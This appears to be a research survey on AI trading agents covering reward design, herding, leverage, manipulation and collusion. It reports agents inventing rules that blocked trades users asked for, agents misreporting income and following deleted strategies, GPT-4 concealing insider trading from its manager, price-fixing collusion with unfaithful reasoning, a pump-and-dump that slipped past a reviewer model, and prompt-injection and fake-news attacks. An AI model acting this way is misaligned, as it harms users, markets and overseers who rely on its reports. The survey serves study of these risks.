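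The correction created a new bias, because purchases worth 5% to 15% of the account now earn a bonus of 0.3 points whether or not the stock is a good one. In the second stage, profit has a weight of 60% and rule-following 16%. If the other scores are equal, those weights imply that buying stock worth 10% of the account scores higher than holding even if the stock falls by up to 1.4% over the next five trading days. The reward for factual grounding has a similar weakness, because it gives points for each figure that a model quotes correctly from its data, up to a limit, whether or not the figure had anything to do with the decision.

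A poorly designed score can also mislead developers, even if the model doesn't change. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026) describes tests of AI agents that trade futures. The tests used a rank correlation to score how well each agent predicted the order in which contracts would perform. In 26 of 28 runs, the correlation was more than 0.2 higher on randomly chosen days than on a private test. Scoring the agents on later days instead gave smaller gaps. Randomly chosen days probably gave higher scores because they fell between training days with similar market conditions. A developer who picked an agent by its random-day score would be choosing it partly for its familiarity with those conditions.

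### Invented rules

The most common problem in DXRG's records was that agents made up rules. Before DX Terminal Pro opened, Barton and colleagues found that agents often justified selling a token with rules that were not in their prompts, such as "Rule A" and "Hierarchy rule #2". Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled a sample of the agents' reasoning, and at first 57% of sell decisions cited an invented rule.

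DXRG removed legal-sounding wording from the prompt, told agents that their previous decisions were context and not precedent, and banned invented thresholds and named rules. The share fell to 3%. The change about precedent matters because the harness showed each agent its recent decisions, so a rule invented in one call could reappear in the next, where the model might treat it as an instruction.

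Barton and colleagues later reported figures from the real-money event, but these do not measure the same thing.

| When | Share with fabrication | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-launch tests, before and after the changes | 57%, then 3% | Decisions to sell |
| Real-money event, over three weeks | 13.3%, falling to 6.1% | All trades |
| Real-money event, throughout | 41% to 54% | Decisions not to trade |

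The rise from 3% to 13.3% does not establish that the fix stopped working once real money was involved, because the 13.3% includes purchases and Barton and colleagues do not say whether they used the same definition of fabrication or the same labelling method. The fall from 13.3% to 6.1% is easier to interpret because both figures cover trades in the same event. DXRG kept the prompt template and model fixed throughout, so neither explains the improvement. Users' strategies, the agents' recent histories and the market all changed during those weeks, and any of these changes could explain it.

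The figure for decisions not to trade has received less attention but covers far more of the agents' activity. The agents made about 7.5 million calls and 300,000 trades, so only about 4% of calls led to a trade. If 41% to 54% of the rest contained a fabrication, that is between three and four million calls. An invented reason for doing nothing incurs no fee, but it can stop an agent from making a trade that its user asked for. The final prompt may have contributed to the difference by requiring agents to stand aside whenever they could not justify an action with the exact text of the prompt or the user's strategy.

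All these figures measure what agents wrote, which may not be what determined their decisions. An agent told not to name invented rules could stop naming them and keep selling for the same reasons. DXRG partly guarded against this by also checking trading behaviour, such as the ratio of purchases to sales. It did not report how often Claude's labels were wrong.

Some errors can look like disobedience. In one pre-launch version, agents with the activity slider at its highest setting traded on 8.3% of calls, while those at the middle setting traded on 10.7%. This happened because DXRG had put minimum rates of inactivity in the prompt as loose guidance, and the model treated them as targets. Removing the numbers restored the intended order. Some agents also read "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold equal shares, and rebalanced towards them at every call.

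### Deleted strategies and false income

Barton and colleagues describe a related problem in the DXAP fleet, where an agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted, and still cited that strategy three weeks later. They attribute this to the agents' memory, which can keep an instruction after the user has removed it from the settings. The agent was probably following an old instruction rather than defying a new one, though the effect on the user was the same.

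Memory did not generally seem to help the agents. Agents that wrote to it more often tended to have worse results (correlation −0.20), though agents that were doing badly may have had more to write down. About two thirds of memory operations were meant to condense the file, but 40% of those made it longer.

Some DXAP agents also reported income from funding payments, which the simulated exchange leaves out. The models may have reported what would happen on a real exchange. Barton and colleagues do not say how many agents did this or whether it changed their trades. There is no sign that the agents meant to deceive anyone, unlike in the experiments on concealed insider trading discussed later. But an owner who relied on such an agent's reports would have overestimated its profit.

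The harness can also give an agent false information. In one DXRG test, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the software reported the messages as delivered. An agent that saw only the delivery report could believe a failed call had worked.

These errors are easier to catch than false claims about the outside world. *Agentic Trading* points out that checking a news claim takes time and often requires independent sources that do not exist. Software can compare a cited rule with the prompt, a strategy with the user's current settings, and reported income with the exchange's records. DXRG now calculates profit from the record of completed orders rather than relying on the agent's own figure.

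## Do the agents herd?

In DX Terminal Pro, hundreds of agents at a time bought or sold the same token within minutes. Yet in laboratory experiments, language models follow the crowd less often than human traders do. These results are compatible because the main laboratory study counts traders as herding only when they ignore their own information to follow others. Here, herding means that many traders buy or sell the same thing at nearly the same time, whatever their reasons.

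Agents can herd without exchanging messages, which distinguishes herding from deliberate coordination. Agents that run on the same model tend to draw the same conclusion from the same text. Agents with different models may still pick the same few assets if their harness shows them the same list. Agents also react to price changes caused by other agents. For example, one agent's purchase raises the price and trading volume, and the next agent takes the rise as a reason to buy.

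### The rush into FEET

All three causes were present in DX Terminal Pro. Its agents used one model and one prompt template, saw the same market data and traded only 12 tokens.

On March 1, 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought a token called FEET within one hour. Purchases peaked at 441 a minute. According to Barton and colleagues, the harness called each agent 12 to 15 times an hour, or at most about 860 calls a minute across all agents. If the harness spread those calls evenly, at least half of the agents it called in the busiest minute bought FEET. Over the whole event, only about 4% of calls led to a trade of any kind.

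The agents also sold together. In the largest episode, they made 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between one agent's sale and the next. If the agents had split their roughly 300,000 trades evenly among the tokens and between buying and selling, they would have sold each token about once every two and a half minutes.

Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 sell cascades in three weeks, defining a cascade as at least 10 accounts selling the same token within 10 minutes. In such a busy market, some of these would happen by chance. The average token had about four sales every 10 minutes. At that rate, random timing alone would produce 10 or more sales in about one window in a hundred, or fewer than 400 times during the event. The actual count was about ten times higher. Some of the excess probably comes from busy hours and popular tokens, which would bunch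 sales together even if no agent reacted to another.

Portfolios also became more alike. The usual measure of overlap is the number of tokens both agents hold, divided by the number at least one of them holds. Barton and colleagues found that the average overlap across pairs of agents rose from 0.304 to 0.473. However, the rules periodically eliminated a token, which left fewer to choose from. Two agents that each pick four tokens at random have an average overlap of 0.22 with 12 tokens available and 0.36 with eight. Elimination could therefore account for much of the rise, depending on how many tokens remained at the end.

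Barton and colleagues report that 92.9% of trades fell in five-minute windows in which agents both bought and sold the same token. They attribute this to differences in users' settings, strategies and existing positions, which led the same model to opposite decisions in the same market. The agents clearly did not all move the same way at once, but the trading could still have been very lopsided, because even a window with 1,000 purchases and one sale would count as two-sided. If purchases and sales had occurred at random times at their average rates, about 87% of trades would still have fallen in two-sided windows.

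Researchers who study fund managers have a better tool, the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure. It compares the share of traders buying one asset with the average share across all assets, then subtracts the difference that chance would produce. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found no study that had applied it to live trading by agents.

Buying in the rush does not seem to have been profitable for those who kept holding. Of the 908 accounts that Barton and colleagues call launch-day buyers, 82 still held FEET when they checked. Among these holders, 89% were losing money, and the average result was a loss of 20.1%. These figures exclude the 826 accounts that had already sold, which may have done better or worse. Barton and colleagues also do not explain how the 908 accounts relate to the 1,544 that bought in the busiest hour. The holders' average loss was also smaller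 than the roughly 50% that the median account lost over the whole event.

Barton and colleagues consider the cascades typical of speculative markets and think the shared model, prompt and data probably made them larger, but they do not isolate a single cause. No group of people traded the same tokens under the same rules, so it is unclear whether humans would have herded less.

An incident during testing gives clearer evidence that a shared prompt can make many agents act alike. Because the rules compensated holders of eliminated tokens, holding one could be better than selling it. In the early prompt, the falling price came before the compensation. When a token called DOGPANTS crashed, the agents sent 4,938 sell orders in three hours. DXRG then rewrote the passage to begin with the payout, and the share of their money that a group of test agents had invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%. Human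 traders might also have misread the rules, but they probably wouldn't all have misread them in the same way.

### The top of the list

DXRG's later fleet, DXAP, offers a chance to separate the effect of what agents are shown from the effect of the market. Its harness shows agents a list of nine coins: the three that have risen most, the three that have fallen most and the three with the highest trading volume. Agents could trade about 100 coins, yet 46.5% of new positions were in coins on the list, compared with 8.9% if they had chosen at random. This alone is weak evidence that the list influenced them, because a coin that has just moved sharply might attract traders without any list.

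Barton and colleagues therefore compared the third-biggest gainer, which appears on the list, with the fourth, which does not. Small, largely accidental price differences decide which coin ranks third and which ranks fourth, so a sudden drop in interest between the two is probably due to the list. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. The agents picked coins just above the cutoff 1.75 times as often as coins just below it, with an uncertainty range of 1.49 to 2.06. The raw counts were 290 positions above the cutoff and 160 below it.

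These 290 positions were spread over 39 days, so they are not evidence of a rush, but they do show how a designer could cause one by accident. If thousands of agents used this harness to trade real money, a disproportionate share of it would go to the coins at the top of the list. The agents' purchases would raise the prices of those coins, which would keep the coins on the list and attract more agents. This loop could hardly form in DXAP, where most of the money was pretend and could not move prices.

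The DXAP agents tended to chase price rises, which would strengthen such a loop. They opened positions 2.46 times as often as expected by chance in coins that had gained more than 0.75% in an hour. Over the next hour, their picks did about 0.08% worse than random picks from the same group of rising coins.

Even a token's name can lead agents to favor the same tokens. For its MEMEbench test, DXRG rebuilt trading situations from its records and rotated the ticker names while keeping the market figures. Over 18,560 calls and 383 names, the models chose tokens named after animals more often than other tokens, even when their explanations cited market data. Barton and colleagues report similar patterns in Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen. An operator who mixed models from four companies could therefore still have agents that prefer the same names.

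### Why models herd less in the laboratory

The main evidence that models resist herding comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, by Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists at the Federal Reserve. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, replacing its 32 finance professionals with four older models: Llama 3, Amazon's Nova Pro and two versions of Claude. An asset's price starts at 50, and news may change its true value to 0 or 100. Informed traders get a private signal that is right 70% of the time. They also see the earlier trades, then decide whether to buy, sell or not trade. A trader herds by making the same trade as the majority regardless of its own signal.

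In one version, the price already reflects all the information in earlier trades, so traders always do best by following their own signal. The professionals did this 46% of the time and the models 61%, although individual models ranged from 37% to 98%. When the models ignored their signals and traded anyway, they went against the crowd. In the other version, the price adjusts too slowly, and following earlier traders can be profitable. Hansen and Lee (2026), an update of the paper, also tested models given guidance on making the most profitable choice.

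| Decision when the price adjusts slowly | Professionals | Models | Models with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Acts on one signal, stays out on the other | 20.1% | 2.6% | 21.9% |
| Follows the crowd when that pays | 4.1% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Follows the crowd when that does not pay | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

The unguided models avoided herding largely because they left the earlier trades out of their calculations. In one round, four traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 calculated that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would buy in the first case and sell in the second. But the earlier purchases were evidence that the asset was valuable. With that evidence included, the asset was worth 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so buying was right either way.

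Guidance raised the models' average expected payoff from 3.8 to 15 in the experiment's currency. It also raised the share of decisions in which following the crowd would be profitable from 37% to 82%, probably because each agent that followed the crowd made the trading history more one-sided for the next agent. A firm that tunes its agents for profit could therefore remove the behaviour that made the models look stabilising.

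The results also depended on labels. When Hansen and Lee used green for good news and red for bad, the models followed their signals 99% of the time. This fell to 51% when the researchers swapped the colours, and in a quarter of decisions the models would have traded the wrong way on both signals. If many models share an association like this, it could lead many agents into the same mistake. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* also mentions the Fin-Bias experiment, in which models copied analysts' ratings from their prompts.

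The largest difference from DX Terminal Pro is that the experiment gives traders separate private signals. Agents that run on the same model and read the same data feed have almost no private information, so each can rely entirely on its own analysis and still make the same trade as the others. Hansen and Lee call this problem model monoculture and leave it outside their study, though the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, has raised it.

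Studies of price bubbles have a similar limitation. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that models tend to price an asset close to its fundamental value, unlike human traders. As Hansen and Lee point out, the agents knew the expected dividends and the interest rate, so they could calculate that value. A memecoin pays no dividends, so its traders cannot calculate a fundamental value this way.

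In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) produced a lasting bubble with eight GPT-4o agents in a simulated stock market. Each share was worth $28. The price rose towards that value when trading opened at $14, but stayed far above it for all 15 rounds when trading opened at $56. The set-up may have contributed, since two agents were told to be optimistic, none were told to be pessimistic, and agents could not sell shares they did not own. The agents generally kept to their assigned strategies even when losing money. Lopez-Lira warns that similar models with similar prompts could react in the same way and destabilise a market, but does not measure how closely the agents' trades matched.

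### Would a mix of models help?

Using models from several companies may not prevent herding. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily calls on 24 large US-listed stocks from February to November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, they unanimously recommended buying 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a fall. Their errors had a correlation ρ of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 3/(1 + 2ρ) = 1.03 independent voters. A majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if the models had been independent.

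These figures exaggerate the agreement because Zhang counts only buy and sell recommendations, not hold recommendations. DeepSeek recommended selling in 27.5% of its calls. Most of those must have come when at least one other model made no buy or sell call, so the three-way comparison excludes them. The correlation of 0.96 is not separate evidence, because models that all recommend buying the same stock are bound to be right or wrong together.

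In a more controlled test, reported in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading situations. They removed the part of each response that could be explained by the gap between the price and the true value. The remaining parts were more similar among more capable models. Models from the same company were not measurably more alike than models from different companies.

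This similarity limits the benefit of adding agents. If the remaining part of each agent's response has variance σ² and the average correlation between agents is ρ, the average over N agents has variance

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues estimate σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so even an unlimited number of agents would remove only about half of the variance. The link with capability is less certain than their statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs they compared come from only seven models. What remained may also include sensible reactions to trends or analysts' views, not only error.

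Whether such agreement does harm depends on the information the agents share. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market and replaced random traders with language model agents. As agents replaced more of the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. They then gave every agent comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When agents had replaced all the random traders, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. The comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured obedience. Song's *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* studies a less hostile case, in which agents look up overlapping information before they decide.

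Models may herd less when crowding obviously hurts them. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) used a minority game, in which players choose between two options and those in the smaller group win. When 2, 3 or 6 of the 11 players were frontier models, those models' choices were correlated at 0.22 to 0.25, while the other players' choices were almost uncorrelated. When all 11 were frontier models, they herded less than the study's benchmark predicted.

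Evidence from real markets is thinner. Zhang cites a study of order flow that found more one-sided trading in hard-to-analyse companies after ChatGPT's launch. This is consistent with many investors relying on the same model, but it is not evidence about autonomous agents.

### How leverage turns a crowd into forced sales

The accounts that bought FEET owned their tokens outright, so a falling price cost them money but did not force them to sell. When traders use leverage, the exchange can sell their positions without their consent as the price falls. Those sales lower the price further, which can cause more traders to be liquidated.

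Suppose traders hold $3 billion of Bitcoin positions, all opened at the same price, with $1 billion at each of 20x, 10x and 5x leverage. Bad news cuts the price by 4%, and every $100 million of forced sales then lowers it by another 0.5% of its starting level. The table uses Hyperliquid's liquidation points for Bitcoin and compares a market where everyone is long with one where half of each leverage group is short.

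| Event | Fall so far, all positions long | Fall so far, half long and half short |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 4% | 4% |
| 20x longs reach their limit at 3.75% | 9% | 6.5% |
| 10x longs reach their limit at 8.75% | 14% | Not reached |
| 5x longs reach their limit at 18.75% | Not reached | Not reached |

Leverage is the same in both markets, but the fall is more than twice as large when everyone is on the same side. If everyone had used 5x, the bad news would not have liquidated anyone. In this example, a cascade keeps going as long as each further 1% fall forces at least $200 million of sales.

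Stop-loss orders can start the same process earlier. A fixed 2% stop improved results in DXRG's tests, but those tests left out how the agents' own sales would move the price. If thousands of agents bought at the same time and used the same stop, they would all try to sell at about the same price.

The largest crypto liquidation recorded up to that time began on October 10, 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs on Chinese goods. The data site CoinGlass counted about $19 billion of liquidated positions in 24 hours, most of them long, belonging to some 1.6 million traders.

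There is no public evidence that language model agents played a part in the liquidations. Alpha Arena opened a week later with only $60,000. Even at an effective leverage of 10, its positions would have equalled about 0.003% of the amount liquidated. Both of DXRG's fleets opened in 2026. Nobody can rule out private agents, because exchanges do not label accounts that a language model controls. But human traders and conventional bots had produced liquidation cascades long before this one.

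No fleet on record has combined real money, high leverage and a large number of agents. DX Terminal Pro had no leverage, Alpha Arena had at most 32 accounts, and DXAP traded mostly with pretend money. At DXAP's typical position size of $5,000, 40,000 positions would have to be liquidated to produce the $200 million of sales in the Bitcoin example. If a coin's price were 100 times as sensitive to selling, 400 liquidations would move it by the same amount.

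## Do the agents manipulate markets, collude or trade on inside information?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a language model agent manipulating a real market, colluding with other traders or trading on inside information. Language models have done all three in simulations, though often because the scenario assigned or encouraged the behaviour. There is also growing evidence that trading agents are easy to exploit, because other people can predict their trades or feed them false news.

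### Three offences and the problem of intent

Market manipulation means temporarily distorting a price in a way not justified by supply, demand or the asset's value. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) describes two common forms. In a pump-and-dump, someone who owns an asset makes false or exaggerated claims to raise its price, then sells. In spoofing, a trader places orders to mislead others about supply or demand and cancels them before they execute. Collusion is an agreement between traders who should be competing, usually to keep their profits high. Insider trading means trading on important nonpublic information in breach of a duty.

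Under US law, whether a trade counts as manipulation, collusion or insider trading generally depends on what the trader knew or meant to do. Market makers, who offer to buy and sell at the same time, constantly cancel orders for honest reasons, so a cancelled order does not prove spoofing. Investigators can look for a human trader's intent in emails and chat messages. The nearest equivalent for an agent is its written reasoning, which is weaker evidence.

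*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the problem with a program that flips two coins. One flip determines whether it trades on inside information, and the other determines whether it admits this. A quarter of the time the program will trade and deny it, although nothing in it selected the lie for its benefits. A model's explanation can also come after the fact. When Shkolnikov had two models pick an option by random sampling and then explain the choice, the models justified whichever option had come up. It may be easier to establish the intent of the person who wrote the agent's instructions, or who kept running it after seeing what it did.

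### The live record

Published accounts of Alpha Arena and DXRG's two fleets describe herding, invented rules and heavy losses, but no manipulation. This is weak evidence of good conduct, because few researchers have looked for it. Most research on how agents behave towards each other uses logs from simulated markets, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*.

In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) surveyed ten crypto projects that present themselves as AI investment agents. Four of them, including Alpha Arena, had public wallet addresses, but the researchers could not verify whether software or a person had initiated the trades. If one of those wallets had been used to manipulate a token, the public blockchain records would not have shown whether software or a person was responsible.

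Alpha Arena could hardly have produced a case of market manipulation or insider trading. A $10,000 account with an effective leverage of 10 controls a $100,000 position, about a millionth of the value of perpetual futures traded on a typical day in 2022. An agent buying that much Bitcoin would barely move the price, and it would pay $90 in fees to open and close the position. The agents had no way to promote a coin to other traders, and they received only public data and news, so they had no inside information.

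Memecoin prices are much easier to move. The tokens in DX Terminal Pro traded in Uniswap pools, which are automated markets that hold ether and a token and set the price from the ratio between the two. In a standard pool, increasing the ether by a fraction f raises the price by (1 + f)² − 1. If a pool holds 50 ether and someone spends 5 ether on the token, the price rises by about 20% after the event's 2.3% fee. A buyer who sells immediately pushes the price back down and loses about 4%. But if other traders spend another 5 ether first, the buyer gains about 13%.

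A manipulator needs followers, and DXRG's agents often behaved like followers. In one case, 1,544 accounts bought FEET within an hour. Someone who expected such a rush could have bought first and sold to the later buyers. Nothing published suggests that anyone did, and the agents themselves could only buy, sell or observe.

An AI agent can influence a thin market by writing about it. *The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen et al., 2026) describes how Truth Terminal, an agent that posts on X, drove trading in GOAT, a memecoin worth more than $1 billion at its peak, through its posts. Promoting a token is a pump-and-dump only if the claims are misleading, and the researchers do not accuse the agent or its operators of running one.

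### Manipulation in simulated markets

Recent models showed little sign of manipulation when given ordinary trading tasks. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,680 simulated 12-minute sessions in which Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 either bought a fixed quantity as cheaply as possible or acted as a market maker. Surveillance software checked for order patterns typical of spoofing and for self-matches, in which an account trades with itself. Deliberate self-matching is called wash trading, and people use it to fake trading volume.

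All the alerts were for self-matches, in which an agent trades with itself, and all came from market making. Without software to block such trades, Sonnet made them in 10 of 30 sessions when its prompt contained only the task. Adding one sentence about proper conduct reduced this to 2 of 30. Haiku traded with itself in 3 of 240 sessions. These self-matches were probably accidents, since a market maker has orders on both sides and gains nothing by filling its own. But deliberate wash trading would have triggered the same alerts, so the order record alone is not enough to tell whether a self-match was intended.

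Blocking self-matches removed the alerts, but the full set of checks also reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15%. Most of the rejected orders were unrelated to self-matching. Sonnet tended to quote at several prices at once, and the checks limited how many it could use.

Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to design a trading schedule that would profit from misleading orders and evade the surveillance rules. It refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection instead. That request was obviously manipulative, and an agent pursuing profit might place similar orders without such a clear cue. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of agents that buy, sell and pay, cites evidence that trading agents can start to behave in ways that resemble manipulation when their only stated goal is profit. The *TradeGauntlet* sessions are a limited test of this because they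 were short and the models ran without extended reasoning.

The evidence is stronger for traders trained by reinforcement learning. Nandi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such a trader discovered spoofing during training. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, a trader of this kind also controls a language model that writes social media posts, which it can use to influence the other simulated traders who read them. The reinforcement-learning system, not the language model, makes the trading decisions.

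Language models can carry out a pump-and-dump when assigned the roles. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, placed ten Claude Haiku 4.5 agents on a virtual exchange for eight runs of 72 rounds each. They prompted one agent, the "whale", to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit. The whale started with $500,000 and each of the three retail traders with $10,000. The models chose their own wording, timing and trades.

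In the run that the researchers reconstructed in detail, the agents planned in private, made public claims about a token called MOON, and drew in a follower. In half of the runs, a second language model reviewed each financial request and could block it. The reviewer repeatedly blocked attempts to exit, but a later request got past it in a round in which the creator's token balance changed. It was given only one agent's requests and recent messages at a time, so it could not see the whole scheme. Because the prompts assigned the roles, the experiment does not measure how often a model would invent such a scheme, but it does show that a deployment that checks only individual orders could miss one.

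### Collusion without communication

The most detailed study of collusion in financial trading does not use language models. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each trader keeps a table with a score, Q, for every action in every situation. After each trade it replaces the score of the action it took with

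(1 − α)Q + α(π + ρV)

where π is the profit it just earned, V is the best score available in the next situation, ρ is the weight on the future (0.95) and α is the learning rate (0.01). The trader tries many random actions at first and later settles on those with the highest scores.

In the main version, two such traders learn an asset's true value in each period and decide how much to buy or sell. Other participants trade at random, and a market maker sets the price. The informed traders' orders push the price towards the true value, which reduces what they earn per unit. If the price moves in proportion to their orders, two competing traders would each buy a third of the amount that would close the gap between price and value. If the two colluded, each would buy only a quarter of that amount and earn 12.5% more.

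Dou and colleagues measure collusion on a scale from 0, the profits of full competition, to 1, the profits of a perfect cartel. When there was little random trading, collusion averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 simulations, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The traders could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate. Their restraint made prices less accurate and the market less liquid.

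Two mechanisms produced these profits, depending on how much traders could infer from prices. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored short-term news, traders could tell from the last price whether anyone had traded aggressively. They learned to hold back as long as prices moved moderately. After a large move, they traded aggressively for about two periods, which lowered everyone's profits and so discouraged any of them from trading aggressively in the first place. The collusion disappeared when the researchers removed the last price from the traders' inputs.

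When random trading was heavy, prices were too noisy for punishment to work, but the traders still held back because of a flaw in how they learned. If an aggressive trade did badly by chance, its score dropped sharply and the trader stopped using it, so the score never recovered. A lucky result pushed the score too high, but the trader kept using the trade and eventually corrected the error. Over time, the traders abandoned many aggressive trades that were profitable. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". When they forced one trader to trade more aggressively, the other did not react.

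Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the study's abstract rules out agreement, communication and intent. The objection to the word is reasonable, especially for the learning flaw, which Dou and colleagues accept would not count as collusion under a definition from earlier research. But the damage to the market is similar whatever people call it. Antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, so they would struggle to act against either mechanism.

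The learning may also be too slow for real markets. The simulations needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At Alpha Arena's pace of roughly one decision every two minutes, 20 million decisions would take about 80 years. A firm could train its traders in a simulated market first, but they would then have to keep the restraint they learned there when trading against unfamiliar competitors. Agents that run on the same language model could skip this learning, since they may share a bias from the start.

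### Collusion between language models

Language models also learn about prices and cartels from their training text, so they may need far less practice to collude. In one experiment described in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, GPT-4 agents quickly raised prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their prompts moved prices up or down. In another, models that chose how much to sell divided the markets between them.

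*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studies a market that is closer to a financial exchange, because buyers and sellers post offers continuously and can respond to each other. The sellers colluded much more when they could exchange messages. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it.

*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* compares 13 models in a simulated auction. OpenAI's o3 reviewed the logs and scored each game for anti-competitive conduct on a scale up to 10. The share of games that scored at least 7 was 75% for Grok 4, 51% for o3, 23% for GPT-4o and 19% for Grok 3 Beta. These shares depend on the judgement of o3 alone, which was also one of the models compared.

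None of these results transfers easily to agents in trading arenas. A few sellers can control the price in a small auction, but the Alpha Arena agents together held a tiny share of their markets and could not message each other. *Agentic Trading* found no studies of how large numbers of agents affect a market, and treats unspoken collusion as plausible but not demonstrated.

If agents did collude, reading their reasoning might not reveal it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* covers a further experiment in which the most collusive model openly stated that it wanted to cooperate, but its reasoning did not faithfully reflect how it reached its decisions. The model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level.

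### The insider-trading experiment

The best-known experiment on misconduct by a trading agent is a 2023 demonstration by Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their users (Fortune, 2023). GPT-4 acted as an automated trading system at a fictional firm and was under pressure to perform when it received a tip about an unannounced merger. Company policy prohibited trading on such information. GPT-4 traded on it anyway, then left the tip out of its report to its manager, although nobody had told it to lie. How often it made the trade varied greatly with its instructions, which ranged from permissive to strongly discouraging.

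*Chat Bankman-Fried*, by Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues at the Bank of Italy, reports that an early attempt to repeat the trading half of the experiment failed. The researchers later found models that set aside financial rules in scenarios involving the misuse of customers' money, but they did not test whether the models would hide it. Their impression was that most models treated breaking the law as one more drawback to weigh, and that OpenAI's o1-preview had stronger guardrails. A trading agent that treated the law this way would be more likely to commit misconduct when the expected profit was high and detection looked unlikely.

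Shkolnikov returned to the concealment half of the scenario with two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In this version, the insider trade had already happened, and the manager asked the agent whether it had received non-public information before the announcement. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model leaned towards a false "no" before it answered, rather than counting lies.

| Change to the scenario | Gemma 4, percentage points | Qwen 3.6, percentage points |
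|---|---|---|
| Manager does not already know about the tip | +33 | +13 |
| The same change, with a positively worded question | +59 | +25 |
| The same change, with a negatively worded question | +8 | +1 |
| Prompt supplies the tactic of hiding the source, not just a motive for it | +48 | +24 |

The models were more inclined to conceal the tip when the manager could be misled, even though the payoff was the same either way, which is hard to explain as random error. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question, and giving the models a motive to conceal had much less effect than giving them the tactic. An instruction to maximise returns increased concealment even when hiding the tip would lose the gains, so the models were not simply calculating what would earn the most. Shkolnikov concludes that the experiment does not show the models had a deceptive aim of their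 own.

Critics also question whether a model's behavior in such scenarios counts as deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the prompt effectively tells the model to play a trading bot with an elaborate persona. A model that continues the story dramatically may only be following that instruction. The model also faces the pressure, the tip and the unsuspecting manager all at once, which would be unusual in ordinary trading.

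However, a deployed trading agent also plays a role its prompt assigns, usually with a profit goal and an owner who reads its reports. If it trades on a confidential email because that fits the role, the trade still happens and the other side still loses money. The scenarios are therefore useful for finding conditions in which an agent might break the rules, such as access to private messages combined with pressure for results. They cannot measure how often an agent would do so in normal use, and the same model may behave differently when the wording changes.

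### Trading ahead of the agents

An agent can also lose money to someone else's scheme. Anyone who can predict its next purchase can buy first and sell after the agent has pushed up the price. If the agent were the follower who spent 5 ether in the 50-ether pool described earlier, it would receive about 16% fewer tokens than if nobody had traded ahead of it. Yu, Zhao and Sui note that agents with public wallets are especially exposed.

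Fábrega and colleagues show that any trading algorithm shared by many people poses a dilemma, whether or not it uses a language model. If the algorithm is public, outsiders can run a copy and trade ahead of it. If it is secret, they cannot, but an insider who knows the coming trades can exploit or leak them, and the investors may never find out.

A limit on the acceptable price offers some protection. DX Terminal Pro let users set how far a price could move against a trade, from 0.1% to 50%, before the software rejected it. A tight limit leaves nothing for an outsider to take from a single trade. But Fábrega and colleagues prove that over many trades, an outsider can threaten to push the price past the limit repeatedly, so that the algorithm's trades fail. The owner then does better by loosening the limit and giving up part of the profit. Carrying out the threat costs the outsider money,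 so it works only if the outsider commits to it in advance.

The researchers also simulated a trading algorithm with perfect knowledge of future prices, using Uniswap data from June 2024 to July 2025. Without interference, it would always have made money. Even a small leak of information about its trades let an outsider take a significant part of the profit. Real trading agents have shown no such foresight, so they have less profit to lose, but a leak would still make them trade at worse prices.

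Language models are less predictable than fixed algorithms because they sample their answers, but Fábrega and colleagues argue that a rough prediction is often enough. DXRG's records show that its agents chased recent price rises and favoured coins near the top of a list, which suggests that rough predictions would be easy.

### False news and hostile text

People can manipulate agents that read news or social media by planting text for them to read. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested this over about 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 US stocks. Text that tried to override the agent's instructions changed its decision 14% of the time, while fabricated news did so 62% of the time. An agent that ignores suspicious commands can still act on false news, because it is meant to trade on news. How an item looked often affected the decision more than what it claimed.

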